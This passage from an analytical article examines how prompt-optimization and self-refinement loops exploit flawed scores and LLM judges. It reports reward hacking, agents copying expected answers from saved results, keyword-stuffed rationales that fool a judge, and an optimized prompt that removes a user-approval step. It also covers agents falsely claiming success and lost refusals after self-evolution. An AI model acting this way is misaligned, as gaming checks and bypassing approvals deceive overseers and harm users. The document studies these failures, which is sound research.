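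These results fit Wu and colleagues' judgment that nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration. An evolved improver can beat its predecessor from the same starting point, in one case by a wide margin, but the lead shrank when researchers continued the run. These results come from a few systems with frozen models and short runs, so they can't rule out compounding gains in a system that also retrains its model or runs for much longer.

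## What the loop is maximizing

OPRO, Promptbreeder, GEPA and STOP all prefer one version to another because it got a higher number. For a prompt optimizer, that number is an average over test cases. Suppose the loop has tried a set of prompts $C$ on the cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the task model's answer to case $x_i$ under prompt $\rho$ is $y_i(\rho)$. The loop then returns

$$\hat{\rho} = \arg\max_{\rho \in C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{R}\big(x_i, y_i(\rho)\big)$$

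where $\hat{R}$ is the evaluator's score for one answer. In words, it returns the prompt with the highest average proxy score on the cases it was tried on.

The designers want something else. Wahi writes $R$ for the reward they intend and averages both rewards over all the inputs the system will meet:

$$J(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad \hat{J}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{R}(x,y)\big]$$

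In the shop, $R$ is 1 if an email reaches someone who can deal with it, and $\hat{R}$ is 1 if the folder matches the label the staff chose. The loop's measured average can exceed $J$ for two reasons. The $n$ cases may happen to suit the prompt, which puts the average above $\hat{J}$, or the evaluator may overrate some answers, which puts $\hat{J}$ above $J$. As with the shop's careless script, using more cases shrinks only the first gap.

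The loop is going wrong when $\hat{J}$ rises from one version to the next while $J$ falls or stays flat. A gap between the two doesn't by itself show a problem, because an evaluator that adds five points to every answer still ranks prompts exactly as $R$ would. The evaluator does damage when it overrates some answers more than others and the loop finds prompts that produce those answers. Nobody can observe $J$ directly, so people estimate it with separate tests or expert reviewers, and these estimates also contain errors.

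### How often the worse prompt wins

Suppose prompt A gets 75% of all possible questions right and prompt B gets 78%. The loop tries each on 100 questions. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the luck in it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.78 \times 0.22}{100}} \approx 0.060$$

or 6 points. B's real lead is only half of that, so A comes out ahead in about 31% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Cutting this to 5% would take nearly 1,100 questions per prompt.

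The calculation assumes that each prompt gets its own random questions. If both answer the same questions, much of the random variation cancels, because only questions that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If the prompts' errors were independent, there would be about 36 such questions in 100. If there are only 15, the standard error falls to 3.9 points and A wins 22% of the time.

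Keeping whatever scores better does the most harm when most rewrites are bad. If a rewrite is really 4 points worse than the current prompt, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points, it will still score higher about 16% of the time. In those cases it appears 2 points better on average, and the loop keeps it and records an improvement.

Bad rewrites seem to be common. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the prompt they competed with. *PACE* (2026) also reports that greedy acceptance lets in many edits that leave accuracy unchanged or lower it, and proposes a stricter statistical test.

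### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the loop tries 16 prompts that all have a true accuracy of exactly 75%. On 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4.3 points. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard errors above the mean, so the top prompt will score about 82.5% even though it is no better than the others. The best of four is on average 1.03 standard errors above the mean, or about 79.5%. If the loop tests 16 prompts on only 16 questions, the best score averages more than 90%.

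Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens wherever people pick the top performer and then report the score they used to pick it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists about it when they choose prompts by hand. It also explains some of the gap between training and test accuracy in OPRO's results.

Candidates tested on the same questions inflate less than this. The luck in a score has two parts. One is common to all the prompts, because the batch happened to be easy or hard, and the other is each prompt's own. The common part moves every score together, so it doesn't affect which prompt wins, and it averages out to zero over many batches. Only the second part feeds the winner's curse. If $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score, $r$ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts,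 and $\kappa_K$ is the multiplier for $K$ candidates (1.77 for 16), the expected inflation is

$$\kappa_K\,\sigma\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.75$, the 16 prompts' winner gains 3.8 points from luck instead of 7.7.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, used this effect to explain why a well-known image recognition benchmark stayed informative after years of reuse. Among 66 image classifiers, two typically agreed on 85% of images, meaning both were right or both were wrong, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Rewrites of one prompt for one model may well be more alike than those classifiers were.

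When the candidates differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. If $s$ is the spread of their true accuracies and $e$ is the spread of their individual luck, the real share of the lead is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. With a true spread of 2 points and a luck spread of 4 points, the real share is 20%, so a prompt that leads the others' average by 5 points is probably about 1 point better. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%.

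### How wrong the reported gains are

Hu and Tang then ran a study with hypotheses fixed in advance. After up to 20 rounds of rewriting with the same 16 questions in every round, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one setting with 16 questions, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points, but the final prompt was on average 0.6 points worse than the starting prompt.

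They also measured GEPA with 16 validation cases. The table shows the gain implied by GEPA's validation score and the gain on held-out questions, both in points.

| Task | Gain by validation score | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation cases, the two columns differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's published results avoid this problem because they come from separate test sets, but it still affects users who trust the optimizer's validation score.

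Larger validation sets made GEPA's reported results more accurate but didn't clearly improve its prompts. With the same budget, the 16-case version could try about ten times as many revisions, which seems to have made up for its noisier scores. MIPROv2 did better with more cases on TREC, where its held-out gain was 11.4 points with 256 cases and 5.8 with 16.

Stricter acceptance rules didn't beat greedy acceptance over whole runs either, possibly because a prompt that won by luck keeps its inflated score when the loop reuses the same questions, so every later rewrite has to beat a score that is too high. The remedy that takes the least compute is to score the starting and final prompts on 64 questions that the loop never used. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains people hope to detect.

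### Requirements that nobody scores

The formula depends only on what $\hat{R}$ checks on those $n$ cases. Suppose the shop's prompt has a rule to forward legal threats to the owner, but none of the 100 emails contains a threat. Versions with and without the rule get the same score, so the score doesn't favor keeping it. The same is true of refusing harmful requests if the test cases include none, and of keeping answers short if the evaluator ignores length. Rewritten improvers in STOP dropped their budget limits in this way.

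An instruction to stop or ask lowers the score. If the prompt says "If you can't tell, leave the email for a person," each email left for a person counts as a miss, whereas a random guess among four folders is right a quarter of the time. A prompt that forbids asking will therefore score higher. To prevent this, someone has to give asking partial credit. If asking earns 60% of the credit for a correct answer, a model scores best by asking whenever its chance of being right is below 60%.

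*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* tested whether unscored requirements erode. The starting prompt required a single JSON object, valid citations, a short answer, and the word "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain the answer. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then optimized the prompt only for exact matches with the answer key, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the task model. On HotpotQA, exact matches rose by 21 to 34 points, but the share of responses that broke the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points.

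Nearly all of this damage came from responses being cut off. The new prompts made the model reason before writing the JSON object, and the researchers had capped responses at 200 tokens, so 14% to 47% of them ended before any answer appeared. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the rise in violations of the citation, length and "UNANSWERABLE" rules disappeared, but the model kept breaking the format rule. Between 26% and 62% of responses opened with reasoning, up from 2.7%, although the prompts still asked for only JSON.

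So the loops did less harm than the formula allows. Although they optimized only on questions that had answers, with the larger cap the model still declined about as many unanswerable questions as before. But each run tried at most ten prompts, and a longer search has more chances to drop a rule. When the requirements were scored inside the loop, GEPA's and TextGrad's prompts kept to the format far more often, but exact matches fell by 6 and 14 points, respectively.

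Refusals have held up less well in agents that learn from their own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45% after it built up a memory of its past strategies, and the success rate of those instructions rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In *SEABench* (2026), agents completed more tasks after self-evolution in nearly every setting, but they also had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 before. The benchmark's tasks came from a search for weaknesses, so these figures don't represent failure rates in ordinary use.

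A model can also drift this way within a single session, without changing its standing instructions. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a run in which the agent becomes more helpful by the measure it is pursuing and less safe than at its first step. In the original example (Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

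Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet test on four models, all now old. Toxicity rose in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5 72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 3.1 405B. If there were no trend, it would rise in about half of runs, so the GPT-3.5 figure is weak evidence of a trend and the Llama figure is strong evidence. When the researchers had the model list safety constraints before it started and consider safety when choosing among variants, toxicity rose in 37% of GPT-4 runs.

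### Why a small edit can be a large change

Wahi compares three ways to push a model toward a higher score. Training changes the model's weights. Selection, or best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and returns the one that scores highest. Prompt optimization changes the prompt. If an evaluator overrates long answers, all three will produce longer answers.

They differ in what can hold them back. Engineers can measure how far a model's answers have moved with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Training can include a penalty on it. In best-of-n, it can never exceed $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws. A limit of this kind is useful because it also limits how much worse the evaluator's error can get. If $g = \hat{J} - J$, $d$ is the KL divergence from the starting behavior, and the evaluator's error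 on any one answer lies in a range of width $M$, then

$$|g(\text{new}) - g(\text{old})| \le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

If both rewards run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 can widen the gap by at most 0.2.

Prompt optimizers usually limit the text instead, for example with a maximum length or a few edits per round. The formula doesn't include a word count. "Put every email in billing" is a five-word edit that changes almost everything the shop's model does, while a page of background on the shop's history might change nothing. A limit per round also lets many small edits add up, and a single edit can replace a whole paragraph. Text limits are still worth having because they make a patch easier to review, but controlling the model's behavior requires testing it.

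Even a limit on behavior doesn't guarantee safety, because the evaluator's error may lie close to the model's starting behavior. Wahi shows this with a made-up model that can give only five answers. The table lists how often the model gives each answer, the answer's true reward, and its scores from two flawed evaluators.

| Answer | Frequency | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
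| a | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16.0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The model's average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A is nearly accurate for the common answers but very inaccurate for the two rare ones. The next table shows the effect of best-of-n under proxy A, calculated from these numbers.

| Draws | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
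|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the answer with the highest proxy score is usually c, which is also the best answer. With 100 draws, d or e nearly always appears and outscores c. The proxy score keeps rising as the number of draws increases, so you can't tell from it alone that you should stop at eight.

Wahi's stand-in for prompt optimization can shift probability only toward one end of the list or the other, and only by a fixed amount. Under proxy A, this limit helps because it keeps the stand-in from putting all the probability on answer e, and the true reward ends at 0.603. Under proxy B, the flaw is in answer a, which the model already gives half the time. The stand-in raises that to 92%, which gives a proxy score of 0.870 and a true reward of 0.042.

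The example proves only that such cases can exist, and real prompts don't shift probabilities along one line. Still, it suggests that people should ask where an evaluator is wrong before asking how far the loop may go. The methods can also combine, since a new prompt can make a rare exploit common enough for best-of-n to find it.

### Loops without an answer key

Many jobs have no answer key, so some loops use a model as the judge. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one such loop, SPO, in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*. It needs only three sample questions. The optimizer reads the current best prompt and its three answers, then writes a new prompt. The task model answers the same questions using the new prompt. A judge compares the two sets of answers four times, in random order, and the loop keeps the prompt that the judge prefers. SPO therefore maximizes the judge's preference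 over ten rounds of three questions each.

This worked surprisingly well on benchmarks with answer keys, which the researchers used only for the final test. With GPT-4o mini as the task model, SPO averaged 66.9 over five benchmarks, against 66.6 for OPRO, 64.5 for Promptbreeder and 61.6 with no special prompt. The search cost $0.15 per benchmark, compared with $4.51 for OPRO. Xiang and colleagues concede that they can't remove the judge's biases entirely, but argue that these don't affect the overall trend because a verdict only guides the next round. That seems to understate the judge's influence, since in their algorithm the verdict also decides which prompt is kept. On writing and role-play tasks, where they had no answer key, they relied on another judge model to confirm the gains.

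The judge's skill varies a lot between tasks. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) ran tournaments among 20 prompts of known accuracy. A perfect judge found the best prompt by the fourth round. The model judge came close on two tasks, but on a third, about geometric shapes, the prompt it chose stayed between sixth and eighth place. A stronger judge, Claude 4.5, reduced the problem. The judge's strictness also matters. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned on strict judges were narrow and overfitted, and prompts tuned on lenient judges carried over better to strict ones than the reverse.

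The best-known early warning is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which one model both revised and judged college application essays over five rounds, using the judge's scores and comments to guide each revision. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human graders using the same scoring guide, and the human graders thought the essays got worse in the last round. The judge and the human graders agreed on steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation.

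A second copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores also mostly disappeared when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, which suggests that their shared history caused it. GPT-4 showed a smaller effect. Both models are long out of date, and the loop revised essays, not prompts. But SPO has the same weakness in principle if one model writes the prompts, answers them and judges the answers.

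The problem persists in newer tests. In *FinLFQA* (2025), refinement based only on a model's own feedback made every tested model worse at long financial answers. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B lost accuracy as it kept revising its own solutions, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts steadily improved accuracy.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Chenyu Zhou, 2026) reports the most detailed test. A small Qwen3 model answered GSM8K questions without room to write out its reasoning, judged its own answers without an answer key, and then trained on its own verdicts. After two rounds, it approved 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Even when three models from different companies all had to approve an answer, they still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

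Zhou got the same result from selection alone, without changing the weights. When the judge picked the best of 16 programs on coding problems, the gap between its approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so it matters most on tasks that the model is bad at. When the same Qwen3 model could reason first and got 84% right, the gap was only 9 points.

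The fix was to make the judge write down its own answer before assessing the candidate's. When the judge was told to recompute the answer and reject doubtful ones, it still approved 72% of wrong answers. Writing its own answer first cut that to 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate's answer throughout. This helps only if the judge can do the task. On the coding problems, a small judge whose own programs were mostly wrong became slightly less reliable when it had to write one first. The method also requires an answer that the judge can check for a match, so it would not have helped with the college essays.

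## Production loops that learned to please their judge

Researchers designed most experiments on flawed judges to make the flaw visible. Companies that run prompt loops on real work seldom publish what went wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong during several months of automated prompt optimization for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality rating.

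The work covered ten test suites, nine made up of legal and commercial documents and one of 54 software repositories. The suites had 9 to 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. Every model came from one proprietary family released in 2026. Wahi ran each measurement once, and says that repeating one usually changed the result by at most one case.

The evaluators differed between suites. In the compliance suites, human contract reviewers had decided whether a clause broke the rules, marked the offending text and given a reason. The evaluator compared the agent's verdict with the reviewer's, measured how much the two marked passages overlapped, and had a judge decide whether the two reasons meant the same thing. In the contract suites, a judge checked free-form answers against a written statement of what they should contain. For the repositories, a judge rated qualities such as readability and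 robustness from 1 to 5.

Two kinds of loop ran on these suites. One rewrote the agents' task prompts, and the other rewrote the code-quality judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings.

Wahi groups the failures by whether they arose in the judge, the scoring code, the reference labels, or the behavior of agents and optimizers that exploited one of these. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, but the paper's catalog has twelve entries.

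### An inverted label that removed correct rules

In one incident, the loop received a wrong label and followed it. A program converted the contract reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labeled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires, and the program labeled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and marked the report as a false alarm.

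In a one-time test, this false alarm would have been a single wrong grade. In the loop, the optimizer treated it as a mistake to correct and deleted the tax rules from the task prompt. The new prompt agreed better with the labels but did the job worse. Wahi doesn't report the size of either change.

The judge and the optimizer both worked as intended. A held-out set would not have helped if its labels came from the same program. But anyone who compared the label with the reviewer's comment would have seen the contradiction.

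### A judge prompt with no rubric

An early version of the judge-tuning loop measured progress by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference rating. The starting prompt had an error of 0.96, or about one point.

The optimizer then proposed a prompt in which the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]" replaced the whole scoring rubric. Models often use such placeholders for text that is meant to stay the same, which may be how it got there. Without a rubric, the judge wrote ordinary prose with none of the expected rating fields. The code that read its replies found no ratings and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The error fell to 0.92, and the loop promoted the new prompt.

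Rating everything 3 can produce a low average error because a 3 is never more than two points off on a five-point scale. Suppose the reference ratings of four repositories are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.25, while rating everything 3 gives an average error of 0.5, even though it doesn't distinguish the best repository from the worst. A count of unreadable replies would have exposed the problem.

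Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this, but also lists the incident among the rejections made by automatic checks, so it isn't clear how the team found it.

Wahi treats both the fill-in code and the inverted label as errors that the loop was given. That description fits the label better, because the wrong label affected an ordinary correct answer, while the fill-in code did no harm until the loop produced a prompt that broke the format. The optimizer probably broke the format by accident, and the keep step then retained the prompt.

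The scoring code also penalized good prompts. One edit changed the requested output from a single JSON object to a list. The agent's answers were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the list, which could lead to a score of 0% and a rollback. One scoring rule accepted a quoted passage only if the words it shared with the reviewer's passage made up at least half of the words found in either passage. If a reviewer marks 60 words and the agent quotes only the 25 that matter, the overlap is 42% and the answer fails.

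### Rationales filled with the judge's preferred terms

The judge that compared reasons in the compliance suites was too literal. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement as invalid. The agent's reason was that the contractor doesn't control revenue, while the reviewer thought the clause belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked an expected phrase.

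The optimizer then produced a task prompt that made the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

In this case the loop found the judge's sensitivity to keywords by search. According to Wahi, nothing in the history of edits pointed to it. Adding the terms was an easier way to raise the score than finding defects more precisely. In the follow-up paper with the five-answer model, Wahi calls this case exploitation and the deleted tax rules a loss of capability. The distinction is useful because the boilerplate left the agent about as good as before, while the wrong label made it worse.

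Part of the gain may have been credit the agent already deserved, though Wahi describes all of it as camouflage. The judge had been failing some correct reasons because they lacked a phrase, so 23.1% was probably too low. Precision in finding defects also doesn't measure whether the explanations were good. But the boilerplate would have helped weak explanations too, so the new score was no better a guide to their quality than the old one.

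The two percentages are also hard to reconcile. In a compliance suite of 9 to 19 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires a number of cases divisible by 5. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates cover different numbers of cases.

### Agents that read the answer key

In the incidents described so far, an optimizer made a lasting change to a prompt. In another incident, the agents taking the test cheated during individual runs, although nobody had rewritten their prompts to make them cheat.

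In early tests, the agents could open files, and their working folders contained saved results from previous evaluations. In a log that Wahi reconstructs, the agent reasoned normally for eleven steps, found the task ambiguous, and listed the contents of its folder. It then opened the saved results and copied the expected answer for the current case. Its recorded reasoning included the sentence "We will output this exact string."

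The team later deleted the saved results, removed the file tools and ran the suites again. The table shows the pass rates in percent.

| Suite | Cases | With saved answers | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100 | 68.1 |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100 | 35.3 |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100 | 78.9 |
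| Policy placement | 9 | 100 | 88.9 |

A score of 47 out of 47 on the contract suite made the cheating obvious, because one case was badly written. Its reference answer required the agent to flag a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, and an agent that only read the contract would not give that answer.

The clean scores may somewhat understate what the agents could do, because removing the file tools also stopped them from reading legitimate reference material. Some prompts required the agent to read a reference file before starting, which caused four cases to time out in the tool-free sandbox. The optimizer added an exception at the end of the section, but this fixed only two of them. Moving the exception to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four.

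A false score of 100% leaves the optimizer no failures to learn from. A loop could also make this kind of cheating permanent by keeping a prompt that tells agents to look through their files. Automatic checks later blocked three proposed edits that told agents to read files or run commands, though Wahi doesn't report that any of them was meant to find the answers.

### Six rounds of repairing the judge

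The code-quality judge was too generous. One service allocated memory in a busy loop without releasing it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, and the human expert gave it 1. Another program had passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave it 4 and praised its error handling as defensive.

The judge was also sometimes wrong about what mattered most. In a compliance test, the agent flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal as the main violation, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon.

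Wahi's team tried to make the judge stricter over six rounds. The table shows how many of the 54 repositories received exactly the reference rating, with the percentage in brackets, and the mean absolute error.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with backend memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
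| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed the instructions about what to look for, and agreement stayed flat or fell. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only made the judge write its explanation before its score. A language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the score can't affect the score. Wahi argues that the model can ignore advice in a rubric but can't avoid a fixed output order.

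The explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is five repositories, and the gain over the starting rubric is only three. Rounds 1 to 5 differ by at most two repositories, so a small effect from the rubric changes could easily have gone unnoticed. The team also didn't test the new order with the original rubric, so the stricter rules may have started to help only once the judge reasoned before scoring.

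Other studies disagree about whether a judge should reason before giving its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that most judges became less consistent when they gave a verdict without an explanation, though a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning first often made judges worse, because it narrowed the range of scores they were likely to give, and recommended leaving it out for both large and small judges. A team should therefore test whether reasoning first helps its own judge before relying on it.

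The claim that new instructions can't always fix a judge has better support. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could spot agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. It tried five judges with five kinds of prompt, plus a stronger set-up that included the full task specification. None scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges seemed to rely on how confident the agent's closing message sounded. Checking whether the agent had changed the records would have been more reliable.

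Rewriting a judge's prompt does work in some settings. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a stream of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Changing the mix of ratings in the stream made the judge less accurate. Repeatedly re-optimizing its prompt on the human ratings up to that point restored much of the lost accuracy, but the best method and the best time to update varied between settings. One of their methods changes only the rubric, generating twelve new versions and keeping the current one if none does better, whereas Wahi's team tried one change per round. Kleinkop and colleagues also had a human rating for every turn, which a company would rarely have.

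### 80% on the tuning set, 51.9% on all 54

The round 6 prompt had reached 80% exact agreement on the small set of repositories the team used for tuning, but it reached only 51.9% on all 54. Wahi gives the size of the tuning set as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If it was 15 and those repositories were among the 54, the judge agreed exactly on 12 of them and on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Wahi interprets the drop as overfitting, and some of it surely is, but the source of the reference ratings may also explain part of it. Senior engineers rated 15 repositories and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team then tuned a strong model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and had it rate the other 39. If the judge was tuned on the 15 that people had rated, the drop also reflects the change from human ratings to a model's. Most of the six-round table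 likewise measures how well one model agrees with another. Wahi admits that the paper argues against this arrangement, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

### How far one team's account goes

Wahi, the paper's only author, describes systems that nobody outside the company can inspect. The incidents came up during other work, so the catalog shows that these failures happen but not how often. It also covers only one model family, so it's unclear which weaknesses are common to model judges in general and which are specific to that family.

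Wahi considers the result on the largest suite, which has 100 cases, the paper's best evidence of a real improvement. One optimization pass raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case.

### Loops at other organizations

Langfuse, a company that makes tools for monitoring language-model applications, published a comparable case with more detail about the edits. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions for a coding agent. The agent's job was to find prompts scattered through a customer's code and move them into Langfuse's system. The evaluator ran the agent on six small codebases and computed

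$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{correctness} + 0.3 \times \text{completeness} + 0.2 \times \text{efficiency}$$

Ordinary code checked correctness and completeness, and the efficiency measure rewarded the agent for taking fewer turns. The scoring used no judge. After 14 experiments, the score had risen from 0.35 to 0.824.

The largest gain came from deleting a safeguard, which told the agent to show the user its plan and wait for approval. Nobody was there to approve the plan during the tests, so the agent never got past planning. The loop replaced the step with "Do not ask for confirmation", and correctness on the three easiest codebases went from 0 to 1, as the formula for the proxy score predicts.

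The loop also removed two features that none of the six codebases tested, and an instruction to read the current documentation first. Skipping the documentation saved turns, but it would leave the agent with outdated instructions whenever Langfuse changed its product.

Other edits were useful. The agent kept writing variables with one pair of curly braces where Langfuse requires two, and a prominent warning reduced the errors. A new step made the agent list every prompt before changing any code, which helped on a codebase with 12 prompts in nine files. Langfuse's staff kept these edits and discarded the rest. Verheyden (2026) later cited the run in *AI is eating the AI engineering loop* as an example of an incomplete target.

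Replacing a judge with code doesn't stop a loop from exploiting its score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, sometimes exploited gaps in the code that checked its answers to mathematics problems. For example, a checker that tests a condition only at certain points can approve an answer that breaks the condition between them. AlphaEvolve also sometimes exploited the mistakes of cheap language models that served as evaluators.

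In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether a better judge would solve the problem. An agent repeatedly edited a website to get more people to sign up, and a simulation of the site's users counted the sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. When the loop accepted every change on the agent's word, later edits made the best version 19% worse.

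The strong judge read all the files, the changes and its past verdicts, and was told to reject changes by default. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted lowered sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The problem disappeared on a task where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded. Park and Choi conclude that a judge needs access to the result, and that a stronger judge without it isn't enough.

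That matches Wahi's experience, but the experiment was a small pilot with simulated users. They responded only to a few features of the site, such as the number of steps and the length of the text, so the judge may have been right about changes that real people would have liked. The experiment followed a six-week deployment in which an agent approved its own work in every evaluated cycle while real results stagnated. Park and Choi offer that case only as motivation.

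Some loops make real progress against a judge. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* optimized prompts for Swiss law exams, and scores from the judge used in tuning rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points. The researchers then read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains, where exploiting the judge would probably have raised scores the most. The new answers cited the relevant law and applied it the way law schools teach, while the old ones were noticeably weak. The new answers were also all longer, and judges often favor length. Ten of the 2,541 test questions are too few to show how much of the average gain was real.

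A cheaper check is to score the same answers with judges from other companies. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, a Llama model both guided the search and graded the results. The paper then had other companies' judges score ten of its own prompts and ten of SPO's, and its prompts kept their lead under every judge. This check might have exposed Wahi's boilerplate if the other judges didn't reward the same terms, but it would have missed the inverted label because every judge would have received the same wrong answer.

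## An experiment on whether optimized prompts reveal their exploits

Langfuse's staff could discard the worst edits from their loop because they could read each one. Training the model's weights on the same score might also have taught the agent to skip its approval step, but no text would have recorded the change. To test how far this advantage of prompts goes, Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, gave GEPA three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. GEPA edits a task prompt after reading a record of mistakes, and they checked whether the prompts it wrote described the exploits it had found.

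### Why an exploit should appear in the prompt

Reinforcement learning stores what a model has learned in its weights, which nobody can read directly. But many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll list several weaknesses in this approach. Models sometimes answer without any written reasoning, the reasoning can drift into gibberish, and a model doesn't have to write out a decision it can make instantly. Cheating on a coding task usually takes planning, so the reasoning tends to reveal it, but a model can flatter a user without planning to.

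Each chain of thought also covers only one input, so someone who has read a thousand transcripts could still miss a strategy that the model uses only on rare inputs. Even after finding a bad strategy, a person has no direct way to delete it from the weights and keep the useful ones.

GEPA can influence the task model only by changing its prompt. If flattery earns a higher score, GEPA has to add text that makes the model flatter people. The researchers expected this text to be in plain English. This was reasonable but not certain, since Promptbreeder's best math prompt was just "SOLUTION".

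### Three rewards with built-in flaws

Hinted MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test for language models. Half of the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One kind of hint is a fake Python script that appears to grade the response. The model earns the reward by following the hint if there is one and by answering correctly otherwise.

Suppose a model knows the answer to 80% of the questions and, on the rest, picks each of the three wrong options equally often. If it ignores the hints, it answers 80% correctly but earns the reward on only about 43%. If it follows them, it earns the reward on 90% but answers only 40% correctly.

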